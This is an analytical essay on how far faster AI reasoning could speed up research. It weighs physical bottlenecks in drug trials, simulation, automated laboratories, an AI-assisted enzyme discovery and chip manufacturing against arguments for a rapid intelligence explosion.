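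Faster thought can lengthen the queues for lab equipment, because an AI that proposes more experiments keeps the machines busier. In the simplest queueing model, jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If a machine is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length. Users of a microscope that is busy 90% of the time wait an average of nine job lengths, and at 95% they wait 19. If the microscope is busy 90% of the time, buying a second one and giving it half the jobs cuts the average wait from nine job lengths to less than one.

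Laboratory work, like a training run, includes steps that must happen one after another. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes how chemists improve a drug molecule by repeatedly designing, making and testing new versions. Suppose each round takes a week of thought and three weeks of making and testing. Ten rounds then take 40 weeks, or 30 if thought takes no time. A rich laboratory could avoid waiting between rounds by testing every possible sequence of choices at once. But with ten options per round, three rounds would need 1,000 molecules instead of 30, and ten rounds would need ten billion, so extra spending can eliminate a few rounds at most. An AI that correctly predicted the results of some rounds could skip them, which would help far more than thinking faster within each round.

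Institutions also add delays. If an ethics committee meets once a month, an application waits about two weeks on average, even if an AI wrote it in a second. Governments can change such rules without new science. But some of the delay has a physical reason, because regulators want to see what a treatment does to people over time.

### A drug from target to approval

Once researchers have chosen a target in the body, usually a protein involved in a disease, they look for a molecule that acts on it, then test that molecule on animals and later on people. The durations in the next table come from a chart in the Hepatitis B Foundation's *The Drug Discovery, Development and Approval Process*. The shares of time spent thinking are illustrative and deliberately high: half of discovery, a quarter of each trial for planning and analysis, and the regulator's whole review, which is treated as reading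 and judgement.

| Stage | Duration (years) | Assumed share of thinking | Years left if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 6.5 | 50% | 3.3 |
| Phase 1: safety, 20–100 healthy people | 1.5 | 25% | 1.1 |
| Phase 2: effectiveness, 100–500 patients | 2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Phase 3: confirmation, 1,000–5,000 patients | 3.5 | 25% | 2.6 |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 100% | 0 |
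| Total | 15 | 43% | 8.5 |

If thinking took no time, the programme would be 1.8 times faster. If discovery and animal tests also took no time, the trials would still take 5.25 years, and the programme would be slightly less than three times faster.

The chart is old, but its figures for human testing are still about right. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) examined 405 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from first human trial to approval was 8.3 years, compared with 8.5 in the chart, and it hardly changed over the decade. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, cites an analysis that found a longer average of 10.5 years.

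Some drugs reach approval much faster. Osimertinib, for lung cancer, took 984 days from first trial to approval, and elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043. Both had effects that doctors could measure early. The FDA first approved osimertinib because it shrank tumours, before anyone knew how much longer patients would live. Elexacaftor improved lung function within weeks. Its maker, Vertex, had taken more than 2,000 days with each of its earlier cystic fibrosis drugs, and Brown and colleagues attribute the faster development to experience and to less uncertainty about what the regulator wanted. If every drug matched osimertinib and thinking took no time, the programme in the table would take about six years.

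Speeding up regulatory review makes less difference to drug development time than changing the evidence regulators require. Brown and colleagues found that priority review shortened the review by 103 days but had no detectable effect on total development time. Accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on early signs of benefit, was associated with a three-year reduction in development time. Some of that reduction may reflect the drugs themselves, since the programme is for serious diseases and promising treatments. Drugs for rare diseases took a year and a half longer to develop than others, perhaps because patients were hard to find.

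The COVID-19 vaccines show how far money and urgency can shorten the process. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised it in December. Earlier research on related viruses had made the quick design possible. Companies then saved time by overlapping the trial phases and manufacturing doses before they knew the results. Even so, designing the vaccine faster could have saved only a few days out of the eleven months.

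Choosing better compounds to test could save more time. In the Hepatitis B Foundation's chart, one in five compounds that enter human trials wins approval. Testing four candidates one after another, with each failing at the end of Phase 2, would take 14 years. Companies usually test candidates in parallel, so they lose less time than that, but what they learn from a failed trial can help only later candidates. An AI that picked the right molecule first would avoid these delays, but it would have to predict what a molecule does in the human body, and much of the data for learning to do that comes from trials.

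Even if each drug still took 8.5 years, AI could start a thousand programmes at once. The first results would come no sooner, but medicine could then advance very quickly. The thousand programmes would need one to five million volunteers for Phase 3 trials alone.

### Jones's model of research bottlenecks

One drug programme can't show how much a whole field would speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, including laboratory instruments as well as computers. The speed-up from AI depends on how many tasks it takes over, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole.

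The parameter θ measures the strength of these bottlenecks. At θ = 1, progress depends on the ordinary average of performance across all tasks, so a huge improvement in one task makes up for stagnation elsewhere. At θ = −1, it depends on the harmonic mean, in which the worst tasks count most. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, the harmonic mean only rises to 2.

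Let *m* be the machines' initial share of research spending and γ their initial share of tasks. AI then takes over some of the human tasks, leaving people with a fraction ρ of what they did before, and machines become λ times as productive. For the same budget, the rate of progress is multiplied by

A = [ m · λ^(−b) · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − m) ]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

The first term in the brackets covers the tasks that machines do, and it shrinks as the machines improve. The second covers the tasks left to people, and only further automation reduces it. Jones uses θ = −1, which gives *b* = ½, and assumes that machines start with a third of the spending and half of the tasks. The table compares a field in which AI automates 90% of the human tasks with one in which it automates 25%.

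| Machines become more productive by a factor of | Acceleration if AI takes over 90% | Acceleration if AI takes over 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 133 | 3.8 |
| infinity | 225 | 4 |

In the second field, going from tenfold to infinite productivity is worth less than a doubling. Under the same assumptions, AI has to take over at least 53% of human tasks before progress can be ten times faster, however intelligent the AI is. Jones expects enormous gains where nearly all the work is cognitive, as in pure mathematics or software design, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

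For experimental sciences, even these results are optimistic, because they assume that microscopes, accelerators and buildings improve as much as the AI does. Jones also considers a case in which AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks and the other machines don't improve. Applying that case to the two fields in the table lowers their limits from 225 to 18 and from 4 to 2.3. If every human task is automated, the limit is 36.

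The model also measures progress per dollar rather than waiting time. At θ = −1 it resembles Amdahl's law, except that the money saved by automation goes to the remaining tasks. If machines do a third of the work and become infinitely fast, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the freed third of the budget also makes the remaining tasks 1.5 times faster. More money can speed up a task if an extra technician would help, but it can't make a mouse grow old sooner. If money can't shorten any of the remaining tasks, the limits in the table fall to their square roots, 15 and 2.

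To estimate how strong the bottlenecks are, Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which put θ at about −1 for the typical field. That study compared people in research teams, so applying it to AI involves some guesswork. Jones also notes that computers do in a minute statistical calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Similarly, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one task in drug design vastly faster but has not by itself accelerated drug design very much. These examples support the idea of strong bottlenecks, but each tool did one narrow job, and a general AI could take over many jobs at once.

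### Is science short of scientists or short of time?

Loosemore and Goertzel think that experiments could run much faster than they do now. They say advanced research is limited mainly by the supply of intelligent, experienced scientists. Companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, but "they do not complain that nature is just too slow". It would be a strange coincidence if experiments had reached their maximum speed just as science ran short of researchers. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that if the number of scientists doubled, some of them would find faster methods.

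This is a good reason to think faster methods remain to be found. In genetics, for example, the Human Genome Project took 13 years, but a laboratory can now read a human genome in about a day, several thousand times faster.

We can infer much less from the argument about how soon such methods would arrive. Sequencing got that fast only after years of work on new chemistry and instruments. It was also unusually well suited to speeding up, because a machine can read millions of DNA fragments at once. A thousandfold speed-up would cut the 15-year drug programme to five and a half days, which is too short for any trial to show whether patients were still alive a year later.

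A shortage of scientists is also poor evidence that experiments cause little delay. A laboratory divides its budget between staff and equipment, and keeps spending on whichever helps more, so it can be short of both. Jones assumes that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. A manager who complains about salaries may have accepted that cells grow slowly. If AI made scientific thought almost free, the same manager might well start to complain that experiments take too long.

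Adding researchers has not always made research faster. *Role of pharmacogenomics in drug discovery and development* reports that the average time from first making a new drug compound to selling it rose from 7.9 years in 1960 to between 9 and 12 years in 1990. It attributes the increase to complicated trials and strict regulation. The increase shows that better methods do not guarantee faster drug development, but it is not evidence of a physical limit, because biological processes in cells did not slow down in those decades.

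A faster method usually needs testing against the slow one it replaces. Kelly (2017) made this point about computer simulations, which researchers have to check against real processes that run at their own pace. Similarly, before researchers can trust a blood test meant to measure ageing, they need to know that people with good results live longer. They have to establish this only once, and can then use the quick test to evaluate each new treatment. They may not have to wait decades even the first time, because medical archives hold frozen blood from people whose later lives and deaths are already on record.

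## What simulation and automated laboratories can speed up

When an experiment is too slow, a researcher can look for another way to learn the same thing. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* has the fullest list of such ways. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI.

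Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster. They illustrate what amounts to Amdahl's law with a shopper whose switch from a horse to a car shortens the journey but not the time spent in the store. But they think researchers, unlike the shopper, can use extra thought to shorten the slow step, the experiment, or avoid it.

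### Ways around an experiment

The supplement lists six ways to do this:

- work out the answer from existing data
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable
- run many quick but less reliable tests at once
- combine many tests in one and untangle the results afterwards
- build devices that run the experiments faster
- prepare for the ten likeliest answers and skip the test

Many rough tests can replace one good test if their errors are random. Averaging *n* results divides the random error by √n, so the average of 100 runs of a test with ten times the error is as precise as one run of the good test. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the runs share. For example, a thousand one-month studies of mice can't reveal a side effect that appears in the second year.

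Testing compounds in mixtures can save whole rounds of work. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. A chemist can number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit. Each compound goes into the mixtures where its number has a 1. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1, so ten tests in a single round replace 1,000 separate ones. The method fails if compounds interfere with each other, and it needs a more complex design if several of them work.

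Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could speed up experiments by ordering a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug the AI would test, or one that responds to radio signals so that the AI needn't wait for laboratory staff. Either would save handling time, but the bacteria would still need time to grow, and somebody would first have to develop them through ordinary experiments.

Preparing for every likely answer works best when there are few open questions. One question with ten possible answers needs at most ten designs. Five independent questions with ten possible answers each have 100,000 combinations of answers, and a single device that works for all of them may be impossible or very expensive.

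### Einstein, the genome and space probes

The main example of learning from existing data is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Yudkowsky and Soares write that astronomers took eight years to test it on new data, by measuring how the sun bends starlight during an eclipse, and that the wait blocked no real progress. But Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and the eclipse was in May 1919, three and a half years later. The wait was eight years only if counted from 1911, when he used an earlier version of his ideas to predict about half the correct bending. Rain spoiled an attempt to measure the effect in 1912, and the First World War spoiled another in 1914. By the time astronomers succeeded, Einstein had corrected the value without any eclipse data, so the true history supports the case for thought somewhat better than the supplement's version does.

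The theory also explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, that Newton's theory could not. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this was strong evidence before the eclipse. But the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had found the drift in 1859 using observations that went back to 1697. Einstein didn't need new data because other people had already spent a century and a half collecting these observations.

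They add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested the theory in less than a day with clocks on satellites. That is about right, because a clock on a GPS satellite gains roughly 38 microseconds a day, which an atomic clock can easily measure. But the one-day test depends on decades of earlier physical work, since nobody had a caesium atomic clock until 1955 or a satellite until 1957.

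They also use GPS as their example of preparing for both outcomes, writing that the satellites had two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. In 1977 engineers actually launched a test satellite with a caesium clock and a correction they could switch on from the ground. They left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the drift was within 1% of the prediction, and then switched it on. The design meant that a wrong guess would not have required another launch, but the engineers still ran the test.

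The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement uses the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people removing bottlenecks as they meet them. It correctly says that the project finished under budget and in 13 years instead of the planned 15. Its claim that most of the mapping happened in the final two years is less accurate. The project produced most of its draft sequence in little more than a year before June 2000, and spent much of the remaining time filling gaps and correcting errors. Better machines made that pace possible after years of slower work. The original plan had already counted on better methods, so the two years saved understate how much they helped. Still, a large and well-funded effort to remove bottlenecks beat its schedule by only 13%.

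Engineers can't easily experiment on a space probe after launch, so they plan it with great care and fit it with instruments that can be used for experiments nobody has thought of yet. Software developers can test their work easily, so they tend to try things and fix what breaks. But probe builders also spend years shaking, heating and freezing their hardware on the ground. Careful thought replaces some of their tests and makes the others more useful.

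All these cases except the genome come from physics and engineering, where a few equations describe a wide range of events. Nobody has equations like that for a cell. How much calculation can replace experiments therefore depends on whether researchers have an accurate enough model.

### How a simulation replaces an experiment

A simulation calculates how something would behave, using a set of rules called a model. Researchers can derive the rules from known laws, such as Newton's laws for a robot's arm, or train a neural network on past measurements. They then run the model on thousands or millions of possible designs, build the most promising ones and measure whether they behave as predicted. If the predictions are wrong, researchers can use the measurements to improve the model.

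Even an accurate model usually leaves many experiments to do. Suppose 100 of a million candidate compounds would work as a drug, and a model classifies 99% of both good and bad compounds correctly. It will select 99 of the good compounds and about 10,000 of the bad ones. The laboratory then has to test about 10,100 compounds instead of a million, and only about one in 100 of them will work. If the laboratory could have tested all million at the same time, the model saves money but not time.

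The calculation itself can also be slow. In principle, quantum mechanics determines almost everything that chemists measure, but an exact calculation must keep track of every way the electrons can occupy the available places, called orbitals. With *n* electrons in *n* orbitals, half of them spinning each way, the number of arrangements is

C(n, n/2)²

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Ten electrons have about 64,000 arrangements and 20 have 34 billion. Forty have 1.9 × 10²², and storing one number for each would take about 150 billion terabytes. A molecule of caffeine has 102 electrons. Each extra electron and orbital multiplies the work by about four, so a computer a million times more powerful could handle only about ten more.

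Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular method, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of all their possible arrangements. Its computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about 1,000 times as long. A neural network trained on the results can estimate the energy of a new arrangement of atoms from each atom's surroundings. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of atoms, and for large systems it can be thousands of times faster. But the network reproduces any errors in the density functional calculations it was trained on, and it becomes unreliable for materials unlike its training examples.

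Simulating the motion of atoms takes a lot of computing for a different reason. Atoms vibrate so fast that the calculation has to advance about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, and each step needs the result of the one before. Simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. In 2010, a supercomputer called Anton, built for this purpose by the company D. E. Shaw Research, took months to simulate one millisecond of a small protein's motion. Its successor, Anton 3, can simulate on the order of 100 microseconds a day. At that rate, simulating one second would take 27 years, so it is better to observe the real protein when that is possible.

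Learned models can skip many of these steps. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates thousands of a protein's possible shapes per hour on one GPU and estimates how common each is. Its typical error is about one kilocalorie per mole, enough to make the predicted ratio of one shape to another wrong by a factor of five. The researchers trained it on conventional simulations covering 200 milliseconds of protein motion and on about 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability. BioEmu doesn't show how long a protein takes to change from one shape to another.

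### Proteins, materials and robots

Predicting protein structure is the best-known success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a competition to predict structures that had already been measured but were withheld from the entrants. Its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of an ordinary-sized protein in minutes.

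DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 each. Laboratories had to do these experiments first, but only once, and DeepMind has since used the results to predict more than 200 million structures.

The predictions also have limits that matter for drug design. Many proteins switch between shapes, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one. It is poor at predicting how a single mutation changes a protein's stability. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in 2023 and found serious errors in about a tenth of those it had rated most reliable. Biologists can often save months by starting from a predicted shape, but they still have to measure the parts that an important decision depends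 on.

Materials science has less data to learn from. In 2023 DeepMind published GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal is stable. Its energy estimates differed from those of density functional theory by about 11 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, but this measures agreement with another calculation, not with experiments. GNoME proposed about 380,000 stable crystals. Laboratories had already made 736 of them independently, which is encouraging but covers only 0.2% of the list. A stable crystal may also be useless, or nobody may know how to make it.

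Robot control is the most favourable of the three cases because the laws of motion are known and a real robot can check the result in minutes. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position by running thousands of simulated hands at once. The simulations collected about 100 years of experience in 50 hours, roughly 17,500 times faster than a single real hand could have. The simulated hand typically made 50 successful turns in a row, the most the test allowed, while the real hand typically made 13.

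Real friction, weight and motor delays differ slightly from their values in the simulator. OpenAI varied these values at random during training so that the robot hand learned to succeed under many conditions. Without that variation, the real hand typically managed no turns. Training with it took about 30 times as much simulated experience, so more computing made up for not knowing the physical details exactly.

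Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone in simulation in under an hour on a desktop computer. They used a small amount of data from real flights to correct the simulator, and the drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The races were in steady light on a track the drone had practised on, and unlike the human pilots, it could not recover from a crash. A robot that has to handle food or cloth is harder to train this way because those materials are harder to simulate than flight.

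### The cycle of an automated laboratory

When calculation isn't enough, machines can also run the experiments. In an automated laboratory, software proposes a batch of experiments, robots mix and heat the ingredients, instruments measure the products, and the software uses the results to choose the next batch. The table compares three such laboratories. A test here means one recipe or mixture, even if the robots made several copies of it.

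| Laboratory | What it tested | Tests | Duration | Tests per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Liverpool (2020) | catalysts that make hydrogen from water | 688 | 8 days | 86 |
| A-Lab, Berkeley (2023) | recipes for inorganic powders | 355 | 17 days | 21 |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) | mixtures that make a protein | 29,527 | 6 months | about 160 |

The Liverpool laboratory used a wheeled robot that moved between ordinary instruments. A statistical program chose the mixtures, and the best was six times as active as those it started with. The chemists estimated that a person would have needed several months for the same work. They had chosen the ingredients themselves, so the program only had to find the best proportions.

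The A-Lab had the harder task of making compounds that calculations had marked as stable. Its software looked up recipes for similar compounds in the literature. Robots mixed and baked the powders, then measured how they scattered X-rays, which reveals the arrangement of atoms. If a recipe failed, the software suggested another. The Berkeley team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds and called them novel.

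Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The calculations had assumed perfect order, and the automatic analysis missed the disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, conceded that a human could have analysed the X-ray data better, but maintained that the A-Lab had shown what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did make the powders, and the mistakes were in the prediction and interpretation, so an AI better at both might avoid them without faster experiments.

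The partnership between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a large robotic laboratory in Boston, is a more recent test. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how they tried to make proteins more cheaply without living cells. The method mixes DNA with various chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria, which together produce the protein the DNA encodes. OpenAI's GPT-5 model chose the mixtures, and a program rejected any that the robots couldn't make. The robots put tiny samples into plates with 384 wells and usually kept them warm for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so brightness showed how much each mixture had made.

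After six rounds, the cost of materials per gram of protein had fallen to $422, compared with $698 for the best published method. That result came from small tubes, and the same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein in the robots' plates. Smith and colleagues found flaws in only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed. When they tried another of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, they detected nine, but only six in quantities visible with a standard laboratory method.

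It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the method it was meant to beat. Performance jumped in that round, and Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to all these changes together.

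People also wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, results from copies of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%, until staff changed some of the stock solutions by hand. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the system needed human oversight for such improvements, and that the results cover only one protein and one production system.

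### More experiments or shorter ones

Six 20-hour incubations, one per round, add up to five days, less than 3% of the six months that the project took. The rest included finding new ingredients, improving the procedure, preparing materials and working through dozens of plates per round. Even the last three rounds, which Smith and colleagues completed in two months, took about 20 days each. If everything except those six incubations had taken no time, the project would have run 36 times faster. Some incubations also ran longer than necessary, because samples had to wait up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

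There is therefore a lot of delay in this kind of biology that better organisation and more robots could remove. Adding robots also allows more tests per round, which can reduce the number of rounds, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a researcher wants to find the concentration at which a chemical stops a reaction, to within a millionth of the possible range. If each test gives a yes or no, *k* tests spread evenly across the range narrow it to a fraction 1/(k + 1), so the number of rounds is

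log(1,000,000) / log(k + 1)

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time with 20-hour tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 days |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 5 days |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 2.5 days |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 1.7 days |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 20 hours |

The first eight extra tests per round save more than 11 days, but going from 999 tests per round to almost a million saves only 20 hours. The total time can't fall below the length of one test, however many robots are used. Once it reaches that limit, only a shorter test can reduce it.

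Laboratories can shorten some tests by measuring reactions before they settle. Many automated chemistry systems pump ingredients through a thin tube, then wait up to an hour for the reaction to settle before measuring the product. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that changes the ingredients continuously and takes a measurement every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time, not because the reaction was faster but because the researchers skipped an unnecessary wait. Laboratories designed around human working hours may offer many similar savings, though drug trials probably offer fewer because they have to wait for the drug to act.

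### An enzyme system in old data

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced a biological discovery that came almost entirely from existing data. Its researchers had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) attributes the result to Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

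*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, is Anthropic's scientific account of the discovery. Claude's agents searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent noticed that some large viruses that infect bacteria have a row of repeated DNA segments beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, and a second gene of unknown function. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic named the new system ART.

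The search took 21.5 hours, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's estimate that an expert would have needed weeks or months to sift the same data. But when the company ran the search ten more times with the same instructions, none of the runs found the repeats. If one search in eleven succeeds, 25 searches run in parallel would have about a 90% chance of finding them within a day. One success is a weak basis for estimating that rate, especially since Anthropic probably would not have announced a failed search.

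The discovery depended on a lot of earlier laboratory work. Biologists had isolated one of the viruses from American pig farms and published its genome in 2021. Their paper identified the enzyme and suggested that an RNA molecule went with it, but didn't mention the repeats or the second gene. The first evidence that the repeats do anything came from a 2022 experiment by another group, which had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria for other reasons. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how Anthropic reanalysed those records and found many small RNA molecules made from the repeats. Human scientists at the company then put the repeats into *E. coli* and detected the RNA again.

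A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their results. In Zimmer's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Mestre says his group found the associated RNA and protein more than a year earlier. He had also used Claude regularly for three years, and The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on these drafts. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

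Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether Mestre's drafts reached the model. If Anthropic is right, an AI found in a day something that human specialists had also found in the same kind of data. If the drafts reached the model, the 21 hours leave out much of the thinking behind the result. Mestre's four years are not a fair measure of the time the AI saved either, because nobody has said how much of that period he spent finding the pattern and how much he spent studying it further.

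Infobae concludes that biology now has enough data but too few people to look at it. That fits this discovery, since the virus's genome had been public for five years. The next step, however, requires experiments, because Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active and nobody knows what the system does for the virus. Those experiments would probably be quick by the standards of medicine, since bacteria and their viruses multiply within hours. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in fields where checking an answer is relatively fast, such as mathematics.

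The history of CRISPR gives some idea of how long the remaining steps can take. Japanese biologists noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others compared DNA sequences on computers and reported that the segments between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Experiments confirmed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 biologists showed how to aim one of its enzymes at a chosen piece of DNA. Regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. An AI that read every new sequence immediately might have removed many of the 18 years before 2005, although some of the matching viruses hadn't been sequenced at first. It could have shortened the 11 years after 2012 much less, because researchers had to make the tool safe in human cells and then follow treated patients.

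## How long it takes to develop and build better chips

An AI that designs a faster chip can then run on it and design the next one sooner. This feedback could speed up an intelligence explosion, unless making each chip takes time that faster thinking can't shorten.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

Chalmers's speed argument, an early version of which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, shows how much speed the hardware could add. If the designers run on their own chips and the first doubling of speed takes 24 months, each later one takes half as long as the one before:

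24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months

The first ten doublings take 47.95 months, and all the later ones together take less than two days.

Yudkowsky recalls in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that at seventeen he used to ask what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. In a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he turned the question into an equation. Let *y* be the amount of working time the researchers have experienced, and let the speed of chips grow exponentially with it, as e^y. If the researchers run on the chips, they experience working time at a rate equal to the chips' speed:

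dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Here *t* is calendar time and *C* is the date at which speed becomes infinite. If speed doubles after every 18 months of work, *C* comes 26 months after the start. Adding up whole doublings gives 36 months, because the researchers then benefit from each doubling only after finishing it.

Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and used it only to show how strong such a feedback loop could be. The scenario also assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips. If robots and sensors are the limiting factor, he wrote, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead.

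### Adding time in the factory

Suppose the first generation of chips takes 18 months of physical work and 6 months of thought, and AI halves the thinking time with each new generation while the physical work takes as long as before. The first four generations then take 24, 21, 19.5 and 18.75 months, and later ones get closer to 18. Ten generations take 192 months, or 16 years. Human engineers working at a constant speed would take 20 years, so AI saves only four years.

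The result changes if the physical work gets shorter too. If it shrinks by 10% each generation, the physical work for infinitely many generations adds up to 18/0.1 = 180 months. The thinking adds 12 more, for a total of 16 years.

| Change in physical work per generation | First ten generations (years) | All generations (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | no limit |
| 5% shorter | 13.0 | 31 |
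| 10% shorter | 10.8 | 16 |
| 20% shorter | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| 50% shorter, like the thinking | 4.0 | 4 |

No factory could keep shortening the physical work forever, but a minimum duration might not matter much. If the work became 10% shorter with each generation of chips, it would reach a minimum of three months after 17 generations and 13.5 years. Chips would by then be about 130,000 times faster. The length of the delay depends mostly on how quickly factory work gets shorter in the first decade.

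Yudkowsky argued that if slow equipment held AI back, investors would fund faster equipment, which would shorten these times somewhat. They have had little reason to do so while human thought was the slowest step, and most laboratories still shut down at night so researchers can sleep. He contrasted these laboratories with telescopes and particle accelerators, where scientists schedule every minute. Chip factories run day and night, so chip manufacturing is more like the telescopes in this respect, while chip design is closer to the ordinary laboratory.

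He also pointed out that building new equipment takes longer than rewriting a program, and compared this delay to that of late neutrons in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late because they were released by the decay of fission products, not by fission itself. The reaction would have died out without them, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived, and it took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied 1.0006-fold on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Slow factories would hold back an intelligence explosion in the same way only if better software could not sustain it alone.

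By 2013 Yudkowsky expected chip factories to matter little. He thought an AI would gain more from better algorithms and spreading onto existing hardware, and that it might bypass factories by designing proteins that build molecular machines. He suggested this technology could follow very soon after someone solved protein structure prediction. AlphaFold has predicted most structures well since 2020, but no such technology has followed. However, he had a far more capable system in mind, and predicting the shape of a natural protein is easier than designing a working machine.

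### From design to finished chip

A new chip takes months if it can use an existing manufacturing process, and years if it requires a new process or factory. The table gives typical durations for the main steps.

| Step | Typical duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 18–24 months | Engineering work and computing |
| Making test wafers | 3–5 months per batch | Hundreds of steps in sequence |
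| Installing new tools and raising yield | 6–12 months | Repeated batches and adjustments |
| Developing new lithography | up to three decades | New light sources, mirrors and materials |
| Building a leading-edge factory | 4–5 years | Permits, construction and equipment |

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. The factory builds the circuits in layers, finishing each one before it starts the next. To raise yield, the share of chips that work, engineers find a fault, change the process and run more wafers. If a batch takes three and a half months, four rounds that each depend on the one before take 14 months. Engineers shorten this by testing only the steps they have changed, and a cleverer AI might find the cause of a fault in fewer rounds. The range for installation and yield comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about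 two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment, mostly from ASML.

Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Researchers made the first images with extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s, ASML delivered prototype machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology around 2019. This history is a poor guide to how quickly the technology could have been developed, because older machines kept improving and for years few companies needed the new ones. Still, much of the work was physical, such as making mirrors smooth enough and finding a light source bright enough for a factory.

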